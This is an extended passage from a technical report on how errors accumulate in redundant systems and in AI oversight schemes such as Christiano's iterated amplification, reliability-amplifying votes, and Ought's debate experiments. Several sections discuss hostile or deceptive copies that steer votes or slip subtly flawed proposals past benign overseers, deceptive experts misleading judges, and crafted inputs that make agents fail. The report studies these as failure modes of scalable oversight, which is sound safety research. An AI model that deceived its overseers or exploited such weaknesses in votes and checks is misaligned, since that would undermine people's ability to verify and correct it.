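Laplace's claim that copying can reduce the decay of testimony but never eliminate it therefore needs qualifying. It holds for separate chains, and also for a fixed number of tellers who consult one another over unlimited time, because eventually enough of them will err together. But the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of tellers. For any length of history chosen in advance, a moderate number of tellers who consult widely can keep the report's error close to that of a single step, if the single-step error is below the threshold. However, if most of the earliest tellers misheard the source, later votes will preserve the mistake.

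### What the proofs assume

All these results depend on a plan of which components take input from which others, and the models assume that errors never corrupt this plan. A majority vote on three copies of one source will reproduce any error in that source, so the designer has to know where the routes separate. This takes care even for wires. Von Neumann proposed a shuffle that numbers the wires in binary and rotates the digits, but he offered it only as a plausible guess. Nobody designs the network through which a rumour or a manuscript spreads, so a historian has to infer it from the surviving versions, as editors do when they use shared mistakes to build a family tree.

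The proofs also assume that each step has one right output. A NAND gate's inputs determine its correct output, so if two gates receive the same inputs and disagree, at least one has failed. But competent people comparing designs for a transit system may reach different conclusions without any of them making a mistake, and a vote would treat the less popular conclusions as errors.

Votes work best when the possible values are few and known. Von Neumann also considered representing a quantity by the proportion of wires in a bundle that are on. With 10,000 to 20,000 wires, each operation would add an error of about 1%, and after a moderate number of operations the quantities would look like random numbers. He proposed choosing several fixed levels and having the restoring steps pull each quantity toward one of the nearest levels.

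There must be at least two such levels. Von Neumann noted that pulling everything toward a single level destroys information, because the output is then the same for every input. A chain of language models has this defect if every text drifts toward the same length or degree of certainty. Agreement between copies therefore doesn't show that a restoring step is working unless copies of different originals also stay different.

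Finally, the errors must be independent, or nearly so. Von Neumann called his own version of this assumption unrealistic, since a component's failure rate may depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings, but he did not attempt the harder problem. Gács relaxed the assumption a little by allowing errors to depend on one another as long as the chance that any particular n of them all occur is at most pⁿ, for some small p. This still excludes a cause that makes every copy fail at once. Suppose such a cause has a one in a thousand chance of reversing all the copies together at each step. Voting cannot detect this, because the copies still agree. After 1,000 steps the result is wrong about 43% of the time, however many copies vote.

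## Iterated amplification and the loss of reliability, 2016 to 2020

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano faced the same problem as von Neumann, but with components meant to give good advice. Nobody can specify their correct output in advance, as von Neumann could for his gates. Christiano's proposal grew out of his earlier idea of an approval-directed agent, which takes whatever action its overseer would rate most highly. Such an agent works best with a very smart overseer. *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes how to produce one in stages. A weak agent with enough time to make its judgments can supervise a slightly smarter one, which can then supervise one that is smarter still, and so on until technology sets the limit.

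Christiano used the term "capability amplification" for the step from a weak agent to a stronger one. People would then need to trust only the weak agents' judgments, which are simple enough to check. He hoped that repeating this step enough times could reach any level of ability from a trivial starting point. He called a level an obstruction if no amplification of the agents below it could reach it.

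### Ten decisions at 1% each

In October 2016, Christiano described how amplification can reduce reliability. Suppose an amplified agent combines ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad decision spoils the result. The combination fails about 10% of the time, so it is more capable than any of its members but much less reliable. If ten such combinations make up the next agent, that agent depends on 100 decisions and fails 63% of the time, and the one after that fails 99.996% of the time. With a starting error rate of one in a million, the failure rate still reaches 63%, but in the sixth round instead of the second. Christiano's answer was reliability amplification, which combines several copies of an agent into a group that fails less often than one copy but is somewhat less capable.

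Christiano's model of failure is harsher than von Neumann's, in which a faulty gate sends the wrong signal. In Christiano's model, a failed agent may be hostile, so it can choose the most damaging answer and argue for it. He imagined drawing an agent's policy, a complete rule for how it responds to any input, at random from a distribution. He called the distribution ε-close to benign if its total variation distance from a distribution over benign policies is at most ε. The probability of any outcome is then at most ε higher than it would be with benign agents. In the simplest case, the draw produces an aligned agent with probability 1 − ε and a hostile one with probability ε.

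A benign policy has to be benign on every input. Christiano treated failures on particular inputs as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. If an agent is very likely to fail on some question, most of its copies will fail too, so a vote among them makes failure even more likely.

### Three copies and an approval vote

To make a decision, the scheme uses three copies of the agent. They talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system chooses the one with the most votes, breaking ties at random.

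If all three copies are benign, so is the result. If two or more are hostile, the scheme has probably failed, but the chance of that many being hostile is only 3ε² − 2ε³, von Neumann's formula for a wrong majority. With ε = 1%, that is about 0.03%.

About 2.9% of the time, two copies, A and B, are benign and the third, C, is hostile. If A and B recognise each other's proposals as sound and reject C's, their proposals get at least two votes each and C's gets only one. If they cannot tell which proposals are sound, and each approves only its own, all three proposals tie and C's wins one time in three. A third of 2.9% is about 1%, the failure rate of a single copy, so voting does not improve reliability in this case. The table assumes that two hostile copies always win.

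| Chance that one hostile copy beats two benign ones | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.01% |
| 1/4 | 0.76% |
| 1/10 | 0.32% |
| 0 | 0.03% |

Christiano hoped that benign agents would be better than chance at recognising good proposals. Replacing single copies with groups of three, and those with groups of groups, could then increase even a small advantage. If the hostile copy wins one time in four at every stage, eight stages reduce a 1% failure rate to about 0.11%, but they need 3⁸ = 6,561 copies. Christiano added the voting scheme to his public code for ALBA, his design for the whole training process, and moved one item in his list of known problems from "will fail" to "needs improvement".

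### Plans that only one copy knows

A sequence of decisions is harder because early decisions are often part of a plan. Suppose three copies are writing a detective novel and vote on each chapter. All three write a good opening, but each has a different murderer in mind. Once the vote has settled on one opening, the book in effect depends on the copy that wrote it, because only that copy knows where the story is going. If it goes wrong in chapter six, the other two can't take over, and may not notice that the chapter no longer fits the plan.

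Christiano's remedy requires more of the agents. If one agent could form a private state that guides its later actions, such as a plan, the group must be able to form a shared one that serves the same purpose, so that the others can carry on when one fails. Sharing the plan between two copies would also be enough if the third could judge between them when they later disagreed.

### How this differs from ordinary redundancy

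Christiano named three complications that an ordinary majority vote among repeated computations does not face.

One problem with majority voting is that a question may have many good answers. Suppose it has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy of an agent picks among the hundred at random. Three copies will give three different answers 97% of the time, which leaves no majority. Adding copies does not help if the vote only counts matching answers. With 10,000 copies, each answer gets about a hundred votes, and the bad one is as likely as any other to get the most votes, so it still wins 1% of the time.

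With Laplace's hundred tickets, agreement was strong evidence because only one ticket was right. Here, if two copies agree, the chance that they chose the bad answer is 1%, the same as for one copy alone. Approval voting avoids this difficulty only if each copy is also a verifier, able to recognise good answers other than its own.

The copies must also have roughly equal abilities. If the draw usually gives a friendly human but occasionally a malicious superintelligence, two humans who deliberate with the superintelligence will probably end up doing what it wants. Even a hostile copy that can't get its own proposal chosen can use its vote to influence which of the other two proposals wins. The benign copies can compensate by favouring the better proposal if the hostile copy is no smarter than they are, but a much smarter one can favour a proposal with a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

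Finally, adding circuits does not make the original ones less capable, but agents that must criticise one another's proposals have less time to think about their own. Christiano did not know whether the scheme could make up for this loss.

### When a separate correcting step is necessary

Christiano thought reliability amplification was "completely necessary" for designs like ALBA if the new model learns by imitating the amplified system. Without it, reliability would fall with every round. A form of capability amplification that lost no reliability would also solve the problem, but he considered that strictly harder to design.

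Training by reinforcement alone, in which an agent learns to get high ratings from its overseer, offers some protection against the overseer's failures. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and the overseer fails 1% of the time, those failures can change an action's average rating by at most 0.01, so a terrible action will not end up with a higher average than a good one. But this works only if the agent learns the averages accurately, and any remaining chance of a bad decision can grow in later rounds.

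Imitation may also filter out some errors. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, Richard Möhn added overseer failures to a small version of the system from Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiments. He reports that the trained model became more reliable than the amplified system overseeing it, probably because random slips have no pattern for a model to learn. The tasks were easy and the model tiny, and Möhn thought the experiments gave few insights.

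Christiano wrote that if reliability amplification works poorly, "cascading failures could well be a fatal problem". Even if it works, it has to restore more reliability than capability amplification loses over many rounds. He considered this plausible but not certain.

### An induction that needs a bound on error

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applied amplification to evaluating an agent's work. A user first trains an agent, A₁, by rating what it does. A₁ then helps the user rate A₂, which has a harder task. A₂ helps the user rate A₃, and so on. To train an agent to write fantasy novels, for example, the user could rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose, all of which are easier than writing a novel. At each level, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and has to trust the assistants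 with the rest.

Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in training the next. They suggested that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for errors, might reduce the mistakes instead. Their argument that the whole hierarchy is aligned resembles a proof by induction, in which the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps to produce another. They said this argument requires a bound on how far errors accumulate. This is a demanding condition because ordinary induction only preserves properties that are exactly true at each step. If each level can add one percentage point to the chance of failure, the argument gives no guarantee of alignment after a hundred levels.

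Assistants can also go wrong by leaving something out. If nobody evaluates one aspect of the novel, training may push that aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues proposed having one agent divide up the evaluation and another look for missing parts.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a later attempt to quantify nested oversight, gives success rates below 52% in its examples when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the initial overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage should score about 91% of the points against the weaker one.

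### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long critique of amplification in March 2018, to which Christiano added replies. Yudkowsky pictured the amplified system as a vast number of people who each work for one day and pass messages without seeing the whole. He called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. He imagined that these people, who could learn algebra but not calculus in their one day, had to invent an advanced method of optimisation. He thought they could succeed only by operating a machine they didn't understand, so their good intentions wouldn't influence what it did.

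If he is right, the system can go wrong even when every component does its job perfectly. Votes among the components would not reveal the problem, because none of them has made a mistake. Christiano agreed that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole. He argued that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation. He planned to start with weak agents that did no such optimisation, and to combine them without introducing it.

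Another objection is that a system may have no outside check on whether it is improving. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, looked ahead through possible moves and then trained on what it found, and the result of each game provided such a check. Yudkowsky imagined a network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs. An engineer trains a second network to produce directly the state the first reaches after 100 steps, runs the second for another 200 steps, and repeats the process. If running longer eventually stops helping, nothing outside the network shows this, and it is left with "whatever opinion it converges to".

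Christiano conceded that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to eventually converge on good enough answers. Convergence alone is weak evidence that the answers are good enough, since chains of language models also converge, largely regardless of the text they start from.

Yudkowsky also asked how quickly good properties would disappear if each model imperfectly imitated the previous system and the next system was made up of those imitations. A copy of Christiano that differed from him only in having an IQ five points lower would probably be safe. A copy that human judges could not tell apart from him might have any fault they couldn't detect. Christiano expected the copies to "mess up all over the place" and did not rely on perfect imitation. He wanted to ensure that ordinary incompetence did not turn into harmful aims.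 He needed overseers with some insight into a model's reasoning, and techniques for preventing its worst behaviour, to do this. He regarded both as hard unsolved problems.

Redundancy offers limited help within the slowdown Christiano would accept. Yudkowsky recalled a proposal to train a million predictors and compare them to expose the unfaithful ones. Christiano, who had since become pessimistic about that approach, thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". Von Neumann's largest bundles multiplied the number of components by 60,000. Thousands of voting copies would be fast enough for Christiano only if distillation could replace them with one fast model.

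### Ought's experiments with people

Christiano hoped to settle part of the disagreement by testing simple tasks on which his intuitions and Yudkowsky's differed. The non-profit Ought ran experiments on the underlying question, with people as the components. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the question with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, but can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each and work so fast that their answers arrive at once. If every copy also has 100 assistants, 10,101 people contribute about 2,500 hours of work. It is unclear how much of what one person could do in 2,500 hours of continuous thought could also be done in 15-minute pieces.

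In late 2018, Ought (2018) began a short project called Relay to see how people would divide up problems without a prescribed structure. Programmers worked on mathematical puzzles for ten minutes each and left notes for the next person. One puzzle was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes.

One participant recalled opening some problems to find a ten-page document that listed everything earlier people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading it could take the full ten minutes. This participant made the most progress when someone had left a well-defined job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that did not require understanding the whole puzzle. People writing these notes face a dilemma that people passing on rumours usually don't, because passing on everything leaves the next person no time to work, while summarising may lose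 something important.

In March 2019, Ought switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that interesting tasks had needed extremely large trees of work, and that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review each offered an answer, one honest and one designed to deceive. The experts could not falsify quotations. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and for each question, a different judge used the same method to decide which expert's reply was honest.

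After several months, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably find the honest answer. Participants did not discover good strategies through play, and even skilled ones made avoidable mistakes, so Ought began looking into having several people do each subtask and vote on the answer. The trees of subtasks also grew too large to manage. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a final answer.

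Ought's remedy was to have the two experts explore a single branch and concede the rest. If each question splits into six, a full tree of depth three requires 259 judgments, while one branch requires four. This gives the judge far fewer chances to make a mistake, but a deceptive expert has a strong incentive to steer toward the branch where a mistake is most likely.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

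For a more controlled test, Ought (2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert supplied quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Ought analysed 49 arguments, and at least four people judged each step, making 2,722 judgments in total. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

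At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. Depth 1 added quotations, and depth 2 added subclaims, each with its own quotations. Ought chose the passing mark for each depth after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
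| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges could therefore catch some bad arguments without seeing the whole, but the experiment does not show that depth 2 was better than depth 1. The results also depended heavily on the passing mark. Two other settings at depth 2 classified 59% and 55% of claims correctly, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought's employees wrote the claims and chose ones that suited arguments of depth 2, which further limits what the experiment can show about harder questions.

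The best setting at depth 2 nearly gave every judge a veto. An argument had about four steps and 32 judgments, and one very sceptical judgment was usually enough to reject it. This works well against false claims, because a judge needs to catch only one bad step. But a true claim survives only if every step passes, so the product rule applies. If each of four sound steps had an independent 81% chance of passing, about 43% of true claims would survive, close to the 42% that did. In a separate analysis with a different passing mark, the experts' errors in writing the claims or building the arguments also helped cause eight of the twelve rejections of true claims.

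With that passing mark, judges also accepted nine false claims, overlooking missing evidence in eight of them. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", meaning immature adults. The rest of the review made this clear, but the opposing expert could not fit the scattered clues into a short quotation. More judges would probably not have corrected the mistake, because they would all have read the same misleading words.

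## When repeated amplification stays stable

Capability amplification reduces an agent's reliability, while reliability amplification reduces its capability. In October 2016, Christiano worked out when a mixture of the two could improve an agent in both respects. This depends on how steeply reliability amplification reduces the error rate ε.

### Christiano's conditions

In the best case, reliability amplification reduces the error rate ε to o(ε), meaning that the new rate becomes a vanishing fraction of the old one as ε gets smaller. For example, a reduction from ε to 3ε² divides the error rate by about 33 when ε is 1% and by about 3,333 when ε is 0.01%. Capability amplification multiplies the error rate by a constant, about ten in Christiano's example of ten decisions.

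Suppose a reliability step makes an agent less capable, and three rounds of capability amplification more than make up for the loss. Those rounds also multiply the error rate ε by about 1,000, whatever its starting value. If ε starts below 1/3,000, the reliability step first divides it by more than 1,000, so the agent ends up both more capable and more reliable. If the rounds multiplied the error rate by a larger factor, ε would only need to start smaller.

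Christiano expected something less favourable. Benign copies will sometimes fail to agree or to spot a bad proposal, and then the reliability step only divides the error rate by a constant. Call this constant R, and let Δ be the capability the step costs. Let R′ be the factor by which a capability step multiplies the error rate, and Δ′ the capability it adds. Some mixture of the steps improves both if

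Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost per unit of reliability regained. Reliability is measured in logarithms because successive factors multiply, whereas gains and losses of capability add.

For example, suppose a capability step adds three units of capability and multiplies the error rate by ten, while a reliability step lowers capability by one unit and divides the error rate by three. Two capability steps and five reliability steps together add one unit of capability and multiply the error rate by 100/243, or about 0.41. If each reliability step lowered capability by two units instead, the five reliability steps would remove ten units while the two capability steps added only six, and no other mixture could raise capability without also raising the error rate.

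The approval vote among three copies can be an inefficient way to improve reliability. If one hostile copy beats two benign ones a quarter of the time, R is only 4/3 for small ε, and offsetting a tenfold increase in errors takes thousands of copies. Every stage of voting also reduces capability. If the hostile copy wins one time in ten, two stages and nine copies are enough.

Christiano hoped that repetition could increase even a slight ability to recognise good proposals. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues prove a version of this in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026). If a judge prefers the better of two candidates with probability at least ½ + σ, a majority of r independent comparisons picks the worse one with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). On proposed fixes for software bugs, their judge's σ was 0.04, or 0.09 with more information about the code. The formula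 guarantees a chance of error below 1% after about 1,440 comparisons at 0.04 and 285 at 0.09. The proof requires the advantage to hold for every pair, which a measured average can't establish. If the judge tends to prefer a particular bad answer, repeating the comparison makes the majority more likely to pick it.

The judge must already have some advantage in telling good answers from bad. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that in a case like Christiano's, with 99 good answers and one bad one, a judge with no information about which one is bad learns nothing from further samples.

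### Ten calls and a vote of three

The calculation from here on is this report's own, based on Christiano's conditions. As in his example, each question takes ten calls, and one wrong call makes the answer wrong. Three copies of the current model handle each call, and their majority vote is wrong only if at least two fail. The next model learns to give the amplified system's answers directly, so that system's error rate becomes the next round's ε. The initial assumptions are that copies fail independently and that neither training nor voting adds errors.

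A vote goes wrong with probability of about 3ε², and any of the ten votes can spoil the answer. One round therefore changes the error rate as follows:

ε → 30ε².

The error rate shrinks if 30ε² is less than ε, or when ε is below 1/30 (about 3.3%). Without the approximations, the limit is about 3.5%.

Now suppose that three systems vote only on the final answer. Each makes its ten calls without correction, so each is wrong with probability about 10ε. The vote is then wrong with probability about 3 × (10ε)², or 300ε², and the limit falls to 1/300. The table starts from an error rate of 1% and uses the exact formulas.

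| Round | No votes | Vote on the final answer | Vote on every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 2.6% | 0.30% |
| 2 | 63% | 13% | 0.027% |
| 3 | 99.996% | 86% | 0.0002% |

Both voting arrangements make 30 calls per question, but they differ in which pairs of failures are fatal. With a vote on every call, two failures are fatal only if they hit the same call. Each of the ten calls has three copies, which can form three pairs, so there are 30 fatal pairs. With a vote only on the final answer, a failure in any of one system's ten calls can combine with a failure in any of another's. That makes 100 fatal pairs for any two systems and 300 for all three. The gap widens as questions get larger. For questions that take 100 calls, the limits are 1/300 with a vote on every call and 1/30,000 with a vote only at the end.

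### Errors from training and from the vote

Christiano noted that the reliability of the person and of the learning procedure limits how far errors can fall. Let η be the error that distillation adds, the probability that the new model gets a question wrong although the amplified system would have got it right. With a vote on every call, the recurrence becomes

ε → 30ε² + η.

A stable error rate is one that a round leaves unchanged and to which nearby rates return. Setting ε equal to 30ε² + η gives

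ε = (1 ± √(1 − 120η)) / 60.

If η is below 1/120, about 0.83%, there are two solutions. The error rate settles at the smaller one if it starts below the larger one. For η = 0.2%, an error rate that starts below 3.1% settles at about 0.21%. Nearly all of this remaining error comes from the latest round of training, because the votes have removed almost all the error inherited from earlier rounds.

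If η is above 1/120, the error rate has no stable level, but this may not be apparent for many rounds. With η at 0.9% and a starting error rate of 1%, the recurrence gives an error rate of 1.9% after ten rounds, 2.7% after fifteen, and more than 20% by the twentieth. Ten rounds of slow drift would therefore be weak evidence that a scheme is safe to continue.

The vote can fail too. If each vote goes wrong with probability v even when most copies are right, the ten votes add about 10v:

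ε → 30ε² + 10v + η.

A stable level now requires 10v + η to be below 1/120. Even with perfect training, fewer than one vote in 1,200 can go wrong. A voting error adds ten times as much to this sum as an equally likely training error, because each question has ten votes and one distillation.

This somewhat weakens the case for voting on every call. Suppose v is 0.0005 and training is perfect. With a vote on every call, the error rate settles at 0.61%, provided it starts below 2.7%. With one vote at the end, it settles at 0.06%, because there are fewer votes to go wrong, but it has to start below 0.27%. Voting on every call works with much worse models, but a model that is already very reliable may do better with fewer votes.

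A vote's own errors can cancel its benefit, as in one study of language models. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models extract hazard statements from pages about chemicals. They estimated that the middle model fails on 8.2% to 12.6% of requests, and that a majority vote would fail on 3.5% to 6.1% if the voting procedure itself made no errors. If the procedure failed 5% of the time, an assumed figure, the vote would fail on 8.3% to 10.8% of requests, about as often as the middle model alone. The assumed 5% is also sixty times the limit of one in 1,200.

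### Failures that hit every copy at once

So far the three copies have failed independently. Let c be the fraction of a copy's failures that hit all the copies at once. A vote can't remove these, so each call fails in this way with probability cε, and ten calls contribute 10cε. Leaving out v and η, the recurrence is

ε → 10cε + 30(1 − c)²ε².

If c is above 1/10, the first term alone is larger than ε, so the error rate grows no matter how small it was at the start. Adding voters reduces only the other term.

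With c = 0.05, the recurrence is roughly ε → 0.5ε + 27ε². An error rate below 1.8% shrinks, but once it is small, the shared failures limit the improvement to a halving per round. With the training error of 0.002 restored, the error rate settles at 0.59% instead of 0.21%. With c = 0.2, the error rate at least doubles every round. Starting from one in a million, it reaches about 0.1% after ten rounds and passes 10% in the sixteenth.

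Engineers call this parameter the beta factor and have used it since K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, show that the shared term is the same whether a system needs one working channel out of two or two out of three. A checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives beta factors of 0.5% to 5% for logic units and 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices they control. Hardware with a beta factor of 10% would be exactly at the limit for ten calls.

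Copies of language models may well be worse. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives a floor of the same form for majority votes. In its example, copies with a failure rate of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.12 get 0.7% of tasks wrong however many of them vote. A question that needs ten such votes would fail about 6.6% of the time, compared with 5.5% for a single copy on one task. For committees of models from different families that are wrong 20% of the time, *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates that 21% to 90% of a single model's error survives unlimited voting. For models that are wrong 1% of the time, the same formula gives anything from about 0.01% to 58%, so c can't be inferred from tests on harder questions.

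The recurrence also assumes that c stays fixed, which is optimistic. With c = 0.05 and ε = 1%, shared failures cause about 65% of the errors that get past the votes. If the next model learns those errors and repeats them in every copy, c for that model could be closer to 0.65 than to 0.05, and a round would multiply its errors more than sixfold. *Augur* (2026) argues that models distilled from one teacher lose their independence because the teacher's answer drives all their errors, so a vote among them stops helping.

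A verifier with different weaknesses could make the limit easier to meet. Aksu (2026) shows in *Odds Law* that a check which accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by four. If c is 0.2 and the copies only vote, shared failures double the error rate each round. Adding one such check to every call would halve the error rate each round instead, provided the verifier doesn't share the copies' mistake. But if every copy always makes the same mistake, asking again produces it again, and the check can only replace a wrong answer with no answer.

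Checks could also replace votes entirely. One check of this quality per call would not offset a tenfold increase in errors, but two independent checks would, because they divide errors by about 16. Since this reduces errors only by a constant factor, whether the checks are worth the lost capability depends on Christiano's inequality.

### What the recurrence leaves out

Each round is supposed to prepare the model for harder questions, so ε and η may rise for reasons unrelated to earlier mistakes. If η starts at 0.2% and doubles every round, it passes the limit of 0.83% in the fourth round. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* similarly finds, in numerical examples of nested oversight, that success falls further as the overseen system gets stronger.

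Other omissions make the recurrence too pessimistic. Some bad calls don't spoil the answer, and two errors may cancel. Yang and colleagues point out that when a model calls itself on a subtask, it discards the intermediate reasoning once the result is returned, so mistakes in that reasoning need not affect other subtasks. Training may also remove random errors, as *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* reported on a very small scale. If training removed half of the errors that got past the votes, and there were no other errors, the recurrence would be ε → 15ε² and the limit would double to 1/15.

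The recurrence doesn't easily account for subtle errors, because it counts each call as either good or bad. Suppose each level wrongly lowers a transit system's cost estimate by 2%. After ten levels the estimate is 18% too low, even though no copy has obviously failed and three copies with the same bias agree. Such deviations may also interact. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) derives an upper bound on the damage, in which one part is proportional to the deviations at each step and the other grows with the square of their running total. The bound allows errors to build up this fast but doesn't show that they do, and keeping outright failures rare would not rule it out.

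### Why witnesses have an easier task

A generation of witnesses passes on one report, so the number of links doesn't multiply at each handover. If every witness in a generation makes the same mistake, later votes preserve it but don't multiply it. If the chance of this is one in a million in each generation, the chance that it has happened after six generations is six in a million. By contrast, suppose a model's copies all give the same wrong answer to one question in a million, and each new model inherits every such error. Voting then makes no difference, and most answers are wrong by the sixth round, as in Christiano's example without correction.

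Votes that involve no new work also tolerate shared errors much better. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) analyses a tree of majority votes on a single yes-or-no question, in which each message may be reversed on its way up. With three votes at each step and independent errors, a slight advantage over chance grows if fewer than one message in six (about 17%) is reversed, which is von Neumann's threshold. If the three voters act as one voter 20% of the time, the limit falls only to about 14%. If messages always arrive intact, the advantage grows unless the three voters always act as one.

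Testimony is more like amplification when people compile reports instead of repeating them. If a chronicler draws on ten earlier chronicles, each of which draws on ten others, and the story is correct only if all of them are, the number of places where it can go wrong grows tenfold with each generation.

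## Errors that all copies share

When the Alignment Forum republished Christiano's reliability proposal in early 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment that voting backfires on any question that a model is very likely to get wrong. He repeated the point in his Alignment Newsletter. Shah could make sense of the scheme if it guarded against a failure of motivation, such as an agent no longer accepting correction, because that need not depend on the question. But he expected even such a failure to arise in response to some particular input.

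### Questions on which most copies fail

Suppose a model fails 90% of the time on one question in a hundred, and 0.1% of the time on all the others. Its average error rate is about 1%. A vote among three copies hardly changes that rate, whereas it would reduce it to 0.03% if every question carried the same 1% risk.

| Copies voting | Error on hard questions | Error on other questions | Overall error |
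|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.999% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 0.0003% | 0.972% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 0.000001% | 0.991% |
| 11 | 99.97% | almost 0 | 0.9997% |

Voting removes nearly all the errors on the other questions, but these were only a tenth of the total. On the hard questions, where each copy is probably wrong, the majority is almost certainly wrong, so eleven copies do slightly worse than one. Aksu proves that as the number of voters grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the probability that something the voters share leaves each of them less than half likely to be right. In this example, that probability is 1%.

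Voting tolerates more errors when a question has many possible answers. If copies are right 40% of the time and their mistakes scatter over dozens of answers, the right answer still gets the most votes. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, found that voting among copies of small language models could work better on open-ended questions than predicted by a calculation that counts answers only as right or wrong. This advantage disappears if one wrong answer attracts more votes than the right one, much as the number 79 attracted false reports from Laplace's witness, who had bet on it.

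### Security amplification

Christiano had proposed a separate remedy for such questions in October 2016, called security amplification, which aims to make it harder to find inputs that cause an agent to fail. He thought this difficulty mattered more than the share of random inputs that cause failure, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If one round of amplification multiplies the difficulty, and training passes the gain on to the next agent, further rounds can multiply it again.

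His method was meta-execution, in which agents process an input in small pieces and no agent reads all of it. In his example, an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one agent learns only that there is a sentence with a list of words. Other copies each look at one word and answer questions about it. Together they may work out what the sentence means without any of them seeing the phrase.

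An agent might still produce the dangerous phrase while writing a subquestion. According to Shah's summary, it can guard against this by drafting many wordings and choosing one at random. Suppose one wording in twenty causes a failure. An attacker who controlled the wording could make every copy fail, but with random choices each copy fails only 5% of the time. If the copies choose separately, their failures are independent, so a majority vote among three of them fails only about 0.7% of the time.

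Rewording does not help when the content causes the failure. Christiano worried about arguments that persuade people who should not be persuaded. Agents could examine such an argument in smaller, more abstract steps, but it might still look sound, both in that examination and when they examined the examination. An argument that passed at every level would survive any number of rounds. Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example, and was unsure whether such an argument should count as unreasonable.

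Another reader objected that meta-execution can carry out any computation, so a malicious input could still compromise the system as a whole even if no single agent reads anything dangerous. Christiano later concluded that meta-execution could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Even if it did work, it would remove only the weaknesses that the agents inherited from people, not those that training introduced.

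### The floor under a vote

Let q be the probability that a question makes every copy fail. On all other questions, let the copies fail independently, and let M be the probability that a majority of them fails. The vote is then wrong with probability

q + (1 − q)M.

Adding copies can bring M close to zero but doesn't change q. For example, if q is 0.5% and each copy fails on 5% of the other questions, a single copy is wrong 5.5% of the time. A vote of three copies is wrong 1.2% of the time, a vote of five 0.62% and a vote of eleven 0.50%. Shared failures make up about 9% of the single copy's failures, just under the limit of one tenth for an amplification scheme with ten calls.

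The floor applies to more than majority votes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that any method which selects one of the copies' answers must be wrong whenever they are all wrong. This includes a verifier that picks the best answer.

Shared errors also reduce how much each additional voter is worth. Let v be the variance of one copy's errors, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, and let ρ be the average correlation between two copies' errors. The fraction of n copies that are wrong then has variance

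v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

For independent copies it would be v divided by their number. The n correlated copies therefore produce the same variance as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective number of voters, and it never exceeds 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026) worked this out for nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models read pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent voters. Any number of similar models would count as fewer than 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% if the models had erred independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Answers counted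 as right if they matched those of most of 100 human readers, and the test deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of these shared mistakes may be defensible readings.

The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, not how often the vote is wrong. Suppose copies are right 95% of the time on half the questions and 60% of the time on the rest. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.18, so they never count as more than six independent voters. Yet a large enough vote will get almost every question right, because copies are right more than half the time on both kinds of question.

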